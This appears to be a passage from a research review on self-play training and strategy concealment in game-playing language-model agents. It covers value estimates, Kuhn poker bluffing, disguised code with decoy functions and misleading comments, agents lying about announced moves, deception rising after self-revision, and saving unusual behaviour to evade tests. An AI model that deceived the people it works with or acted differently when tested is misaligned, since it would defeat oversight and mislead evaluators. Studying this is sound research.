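Here rₜ is the reward at step t, hₜ is what the player has seen and done so far, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give less weight to later rewards. Training makes the action more likely if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

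The player doesn't need V once training is over, so V can read information that the policy can't. If s is the hidden state of the game, including the opponent's cards and observations, the formula becomes

δₜ = rₜ + γV(hₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ, sₜ).

The policy still chooses its action from h alone.

Suppose a poker player holds a queen and its opponent is equally likely to hold a jack or a king. Both players decline to bet, and the higher card wins one chip. An estimate based only on the queen predicts an average score of 0. The player wins or loses a chip, so the algorithm rewards or punishes its decision for the luck of the deal. An estimate based on both cards predicts +1 against the jack and −1 against the king. In both cases δ is 0, so the deal no longer affects the update.

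This doesn't steer the policy towards actions that depend on the hidden card. Once the player's history is fixed, the probability of each action is the same whatever card the opponent holds. The effect of subtracting V, averaged over the player's possible actions, is therefore

V(h, s) Σₐ π(a; h) ∇ log π(a; h) = V(h, s) ∇ Σₐ π(a; h) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The estimate makes individual updates less noisy without changing their average direction, as long as its predictions are accurate.

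AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program from 2019, is the best-known example of training with an opponent's hidden information. StarCraft hides enemy units that none of the player's own units can see. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, explains that AlphaStar's value estimate used both players' perspectives during training, while its policy used only AlphaStar's. In a test against fixed opponents, the agent won 82 per cent of its games on average when the estimate included the opponent's information and 22 per cent when it didn't.

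The test used one map and one pairing of the game's three races, so the effect may be smaller or larger elsewhere.

### Why the estimate also needs the player's history

A value estimate based only on the true state of the game can be wrong. Baisero and Amato (2021) show in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that the estimate must also take into account what the player has seen. In one of their test tasks, the colour of a beacon shows which of two exits is good and which is bad.

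Suppose the good exit is worth 1 and the bad one −1. An agent that has seen the beacon always chooses correctly, so its expected score is 1. An agent that hasn't seen it has to guess, so its expected score is 0. Both agents could be in the same state, with the same position, beacon and exits. If half the agents that reach this state have seen the beacon, an estimate based only on the state predicts 0.5 for both. The prediction doesn't rise when an agent sees the beacon, so the agent gets no immediate credit for looking.

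The average of V(s) over the states that fit a player's history need not equal the true value V(h). Baisero and Amato also show that V(s) may have no single correct value, because the state doesn't record how much time has passed. For example, few agents will have seen the beacon early in a run, but most will have later. An estimate based on both the history and the state, V(h, s), avoids these problems, and its average over the possible states is the correct V(h).

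In the experiments on tasks with a lot of hidden information, agents whose value estimates used both the history and the state, V(h, s), learned better policies or learned faster than agents whose estimates used only one of the two.

The same problem could arise in five-round poker. An estimate based on both players' current cards but not on earlier rounds wouldn't reflect whether the player had noticed that its opponent often bluffs, so it would undervalue a call that lost a chip but revealed the opponent's habits. Baisero and Amato's theory covers a single agent in a fixed environment, but it should also apply to training against stored opponents, whose cards, observations and memories count as part of the environment's hidden state.

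### Using reasoning in the value estimate

The recent language-model systems discussed here don't use a trained value estimate. Self-RedTeam and EpiAgent compare each result with the average for the same role, which takes less compute than training another model to predict the result. Wang and colleagues keep running averages for each role. These averages correct for one role being easier than the other, but they don't account for what either player has seen or written in a particular game.

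A value estimate could also use private reasoning. In Self-RedTeam, the defender's value estimate could use the attacker's plan, which may show whether the prompt is harmful and how well the attacker has disguised it. The defender would still see only the prompt, but it would get more credit for refusing a well-disguised harmful prompt than an obvious one.

The estimate for an action should use only text written before that action. For example, the attacker's estimate couldn't safely use the defender's reasoning, because that reasoning responds to the attack. The algorithm would then judge the attack against a prediction that the attack had influenced, and the average update could point in the wrong direction.

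Better predictions wouldn't solve every problem in self-play. Wang and colleagues found that language models often settled into games that always ended the same way. Each result then equalled the average for its role, so R − b was close to zero and learning stopped. A value estimate that saw both sides would predict the same result, so the updates would still be close to zero.

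## When do agents learn to conceal their strategies?

An agent has a reason to conceal its strategy if an opponent can study it and would gain by understanding it. Language models plan misleading programs when prompted to deceive an opponent that reads their code, but this gained them little in the main experiment on the question. Nobody seems to have tested whether agents learn to conceal their strategies by training against opponents that can see those strategies.

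### Hiding a card or hiding a strategy

Some games reward players for hiding private information. In Stratego, players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a game in which the program DeepNash chased a strong piece with an unidentified scout, a weak piece. The opponent mistook the scout for the highest-ranked piece, tried to capture it with a spy and lost the spy.

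Hiding a strategy means keeping others from working out the rule a player follows. The line between hiding a strategy and keeping a secret is less clear when players choose their own secrets. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) studies a game in which each player secretly decides which piece is royal and can change this during play, so the secret is part of the player's plan. The paper also cites results from WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, where the rules assign the secret roles. Models playing werewolves made deceptive statements on 31 per cent of their turns, and the other players were only about 52 per cent accurate in judging who was deceiving them.

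### Bluffing in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is small enough to show exactly what bluffing is worth. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card from a deck of jack, queen and king. The first player can check or bet one more chip. After a check, the second player can also check or bet. A player who faces a bet can match it (call) or give up the pot (fold). If nobody folds, the higher card wins. In equilibrium, the players act as follows, where α is any number from 0 to 1/3:

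| Card | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets with probability α; folds to a bet | Bets with probability 1/3 after a check; folds to a bet |
| Queen | Checks; calls a bet with probability α + 1/3 | Checks after a check; calls a bet with probability 1/3 |
| King | Bets with probability 3α; otherwise checks and calls | Always bets or calls |

A bet with the jack is a bluff, because the jack can win only if the other player folds. The first player can choose never to bluff (α = 0), but then it never bets with the king either, so its bets don't reveal the king. The second player has to bluff a third of the time, and wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

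Suppose the second player never bluffs but otherwise plays as before. This costs nothing while the first player sticks to an equilibrium strategy, because the jack then loses an average of one chip whether the second player bets or checks. The cost appears once the first player knows. A bet after a check now always means a king, so the first player folds every queen. These are the first player's average results when it makes its best reply:

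| First player's card | Opponent bluffs a third of the time | Opponent never bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | −1/3 | 0 |
| King | +7/6 | +7/6 |
| Average | −1/18 | +1/18 |

A first player holding the queen wins one chip if the opponent has the jack, because the opponent no longer bets with it, and loses one chip by folding if the opponent has the king. If the opponent instead bluffs with the jack a third of the time, three in four bets are made with the king. Calling then averages 2 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = −1, the same as folding, so knowing the bluffing rate doesn't help.

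The player who never bluffs goes from winning 1/18 of a chip per hand to losing 1/18, a difference of about 111 chips over 1,000 hands. Calling more or less often with the queen can't reduce that loss.

A player that bluffs at the equilibrium rate can therefore hide its card without hiding its strategy. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction. It counts any fixed and publicly known mixture of actions as non-deceptive, even one that includes bluffs.

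### When does concealment pay?

Let p be the chance that an opponent reads a strategy, L the average loss if the opponent understands it, and c the cost of concealing it. Concealment pays when

pL > c.

The earlier program plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who reads it wins 250 points on average over 1,000 throws. If the opponent has a 40 per cent chance of reading it, the program's expected loss is 100 points, so a perfect disguise is worth up to 100 points.

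But an opponent who can watch the throws will notice the bias after about 100 of them anyway. Hiding the code then saves only the roughly 25 points that an opponent who read it would win in those first throws, and the disguise is worth at most 10 points, or at most 5 if it works only half the time.

For an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game, L is zero, so an agent gains nothing by concealing the strategy. L can be negative, as in program equilibrium, where programs cooperate because they can read each other.

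The loss also has to affect the agent that could have prevented it. In policy-space response oracles, a new program's score comes from matches against older stored opponents, none of which was a response to it, so being easy to read doesn't lower its score. A later program may exploit it, but this affects only the later program's score. In CodeClash, by contrast, the same model keeps playing from round to round and loses games if its opponent finds a weakness in its code. Even there p can be small, since GPT-5 rarely opened its opponent's code.

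### How well can models read a disguised program?

An agent whose opponents can read its code can make the program hard to follow or make it look like a different one. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models cope with hard-to-follow code. They took 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library. A model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

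The models also read versions without comments or meaningful class names, and others with every name replaced by a random string. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for five of the twelve models, all of which reasoned before answering.

| Model | Original code | No comments or class names | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
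| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the effect of scrambling names as minor, which is fair for the strongest models. But scrambling lowered the accuracy of all ten models they prompted to reason step by step, and raised their average error rate from 17.5 to 23.7 per cent. It therefore protects somewhat against weak readers but little against strong ones. Models also made significantly more mistakes on programs that use random choices.

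The scrambled versions remove clues without adding false ones, so we can't tell from these results how easily a misleading comment would fool a model. Predicting whether a program always cooperates is also easier than working out how to beat it.

### Agents told to cooperate, win or deceive

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents write programs for two games, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player gets one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour.

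Each agent wrote ten programs in a row. Before writing each new one, it read its opponent's previous program and the full history of play. The finished program also received the opponent's current source code during the match. The agent described its strategy in prose before turning it into code, and only this description was hidden from the opponent.

All the agents used Kimi-K2 with fixed weights and no training for these games, and they differed only in their prompts. The first prompt asked for the highest score by cooperative means, without deception. The second asked only for the highest score. The third also invited the agent to mislead its opponent, reminded it that the opponent would read its code, and told it to describe any deception in the private plan.

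GPT-4o classified the programs, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used each type's average payoffs to simulate how its share of a population would change. They ran every pairing of agents ten times.

| Agent's aim | What its programs did | Coin Game population | Prisoner's dilemma population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative score | Mostly defended against the opponent's last program; sometimes copied it | Dies out | Stable |
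| Highest score | Mixed defence and exploitation | Takes over | Not a stable outcome |
| Highest score by deception | Tried to exploit the opponent most often; the only agents to use feints often | Dies out | Stable |

A feint here is a program that seems mainly designed to mislead. The paper charts how often these features appear but gives only one number: from the second round on, 9.9 per cent of programs had no clear link to the opponent's previous program. GPT-4o also read the private plans, where the deceptive agents were supposed to explain their tricks, so it may have found feints that an opponent would have missed.

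The score-maximizing agents rarely used feints, although they played the same games as the deceptive agents and their code was equally visible. Ten rounds of seeing each other's code were apparently not enough to make feints common without an instruction to deceive. But the experiment had no group with hidden code, so it can't show whether visibility had a smaller effect.

The deceptive agents didn't do substantially better than their opponents in either game. Their stability in the prisoner's dilemma is weak evidence that deception works, because a population that always defects is also stable in that game. The simulation also treats the average payoffs as exact, although they come from a limited number of matches.

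The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round, when the models had no earlier program to study. They did this much less in later rounds, so a disguise then mainly had to fool the language model that read the code between rounds.

### A disguise that mostly disappeared

The paper includes the plan and finished code of one deceptive agent, from the ninth round of a Coin Game. The agent had worked out from its opponent's code that the opponent chased coins by a simple greedy rule. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's reply to each possible move and pick the move with the best result.

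The plan also included disguising the program with a decoy function that looked like a greedy rule but had no real role, vague names for the functions that made the predictions, and a comment calling the program a "slightly improved greedy heuristic".

Little of this reached the finished program. It has no decoy, and it has no comments, perhaps because the coding prompt told the model to omit them. One function has a vague name, but the main loop openly calculates the opponent's next move and scores the outcome.

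The program also contains a mistake. It swaps the two players' coins when it predicts where the opponent will go, but scores the result using the unswapped coins, so it will often predict the wrong move. An opponent that had read the plan would have expected a stronger program than the one it faced.

### Misleading an opponent that watches

If opponents can see only an agent's behaviour, its code can be completely plain. The agent benefits if its next action is hard to predict from its past ones. It can choose at random, follow a rule that is hard to infer (such as one based on the digits of pi), or establish a misleading pattern and then break it.

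Ahmadi and colleagues study the last of these. Their example from ordinary life is a pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money. They define a "deception bonus" for a game of T rounds:

bonus = (highest total score from any sequence of actions) − T × (average score from the best announced mixture).

In one of their games, the player in effect chooses heads or tails, winning a point if the opponent guesses wrong and losing one if the opponent guesses right. The opponent can also pass for a tiny reward. It guesses heads first and from then on takes whichever option would have done best against the player's past choices.

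A player who announces that it will toss a fair coin averages zero. Suppose it instead alternates, starting with tails, against an opponent that counts past choices. Except on its first guess, the opponent passes whenever the counts are equal. Otherwise it guesses tails, which is ahead by one, just as the player switches to heads. Over 1,000 rounds, the player wins 501 and never loses. This works only because the opponent ignores the order of past choices, which would soon reveal the alternation.

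The bonus is zero in some games, such as when one action is always best for the opponent. Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that finding even an approximately optimal sequence against this kind of opponent is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every game. A learner may therefore find simple tricks and miss better ones.

If opponents test an agent, it has a reason to act differently during the tests. Rahmani and colleagues kept the code of the targets in RevengeBench fixed, so the targets could not learn to do this. An agent that could revise its program might save its unusual behaviour for rare situations. If a situation comes up in one match in 100, a set of 100 test matches has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. But an agent that hides a behaviour this way also has few chances to win points with it.

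### Reasons that don't match actions

If an opponent could read an agent's reasoning, and the agent's reward depended only on the result, training would favour reasoning that misled the opponent about what the agent would do. Self-RedTeam doesn't create this incentive, because Liu and colleagues hide each side's reasoning from the other.

The closest evidence comes from a simulation described in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), in which language model agents publicly announced what they would do on the next turn. Their next action didn't match the announcement in 44 per cent of cases even when they had no permission to lie, and in 65 per cent when they did. Most of the increase came from agents naming one target and attacking another, which rose from 17 to 34 per cent.

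The paper counts every mismatch as a lie, but some agents may have changed their minds after seeing what the others did. Agents also write announcements for others to read. Reasoning that an agent wrote to plan its own move would probably be more informative, at least until training gave the agent a reason to mislead.

### Self-play with a secret word

Self-play has rewarded agents for hiding their intentions since at least 2022, when agents with secret roles in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* received an extra reward for deceiving the other players. The SPAG method, from *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024), uses a game whose rules already give players an incentive to deceive.

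In the game Adversarial Taboo, only the attacker knows a target word. It tries to get the defender to say the word without realising, and can't say it first. The defender wins by guessing the word, but loses if the guess is wrong. An attacker that steers the conversation too openly gives the word away. The defender always knows the attacker's goal, so the attacker has to hide only the word and where the conversation is heading.

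One language model played both roles. It first imitated games played by GPT-4, then went through three rounds of self-play on a vocabulary of 50,000 common words. Each round reinforced only what the winner of each game said. LLaMA-2-7B's average score on eight general benchmarks rose from 50.2 after imitation to 52.6 after self-play, and the trained models won more often against GPT-4.

Cheng and colleagues didn't measure concealment, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether the models learned to bluff or cheat. The attackers may have won by asking better questions rather than by hiding their intentions. Defenders also improved with each round.

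Later work has mostly left this question open. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) reports how training affects win rates, and *EpiAgent* trains agents to infer what opponents are hiding. *Four Bridges* (2026) lists several recent reports of language models deceiving each other without being told to, in settings from simple matrix games to long simulations.

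Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, did measure deception before and after agents revised their strategies. Two agents with private profiles of their abilities and costs competed for a contract, and a client chose between them on the basis of their public statements. An agent then reviewed the session and rewrote its own instructions once, without any change to its weights. The table averages the results for six models whose prompts didn't mention deception:

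| Measure | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with deceptive content | 48% | 63% |
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |

The extra deception may not have caused the extra wins, since the agents could have improved their bids in other ways. When the revision aimed for honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract while using deception in only about 40 per cent of its turns. Deception was also common from the start, with at least one false claim in more than 80 per cent of sessions. These agents mainly hid facts about themselves, and Ying and colleagues didn't vary what their competitors could see.

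### The missing experiment

No study appears to vary what opponents can see during training and then measure how well agents conceal their strategies, although one could easily go unnoticed in such a new field. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite 2020 work by Hutter in which reinforcement learning agents trained with transparent opponents, but the result they report is about cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues treat transparency as something a designer can adjust, but only in theory. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports that training for task success made deception almost universal when human raters saw only part of an agent's work, but the raters weren't opponents.

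An experiment could train several groups of agents that differ only in what their opponents see between matches: nothing, the code, the record of play or the reasoning. The experimenters would then freeze the agents and have the same set of language models predict their moves in new situations. Each predictor would get the same information about every group, including groups whose opponents didn't see that information during training.

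Programs that are harder to predict may simply be more complicated. In the Coin Game, for example, programs grew more complex over most of the ten rounds, probably because the game rewards planning. To check for deliberate disguise, the experimenters could remove the comments and meaningful names and repeat the predictions. Removing accurate comments and names should make the predictions worse or leave them unchanged, so an improvement would mean that some of them had been misleading. The same test works for an agent's reasoning, which is misleading if readers predict the agent's moves better without it.
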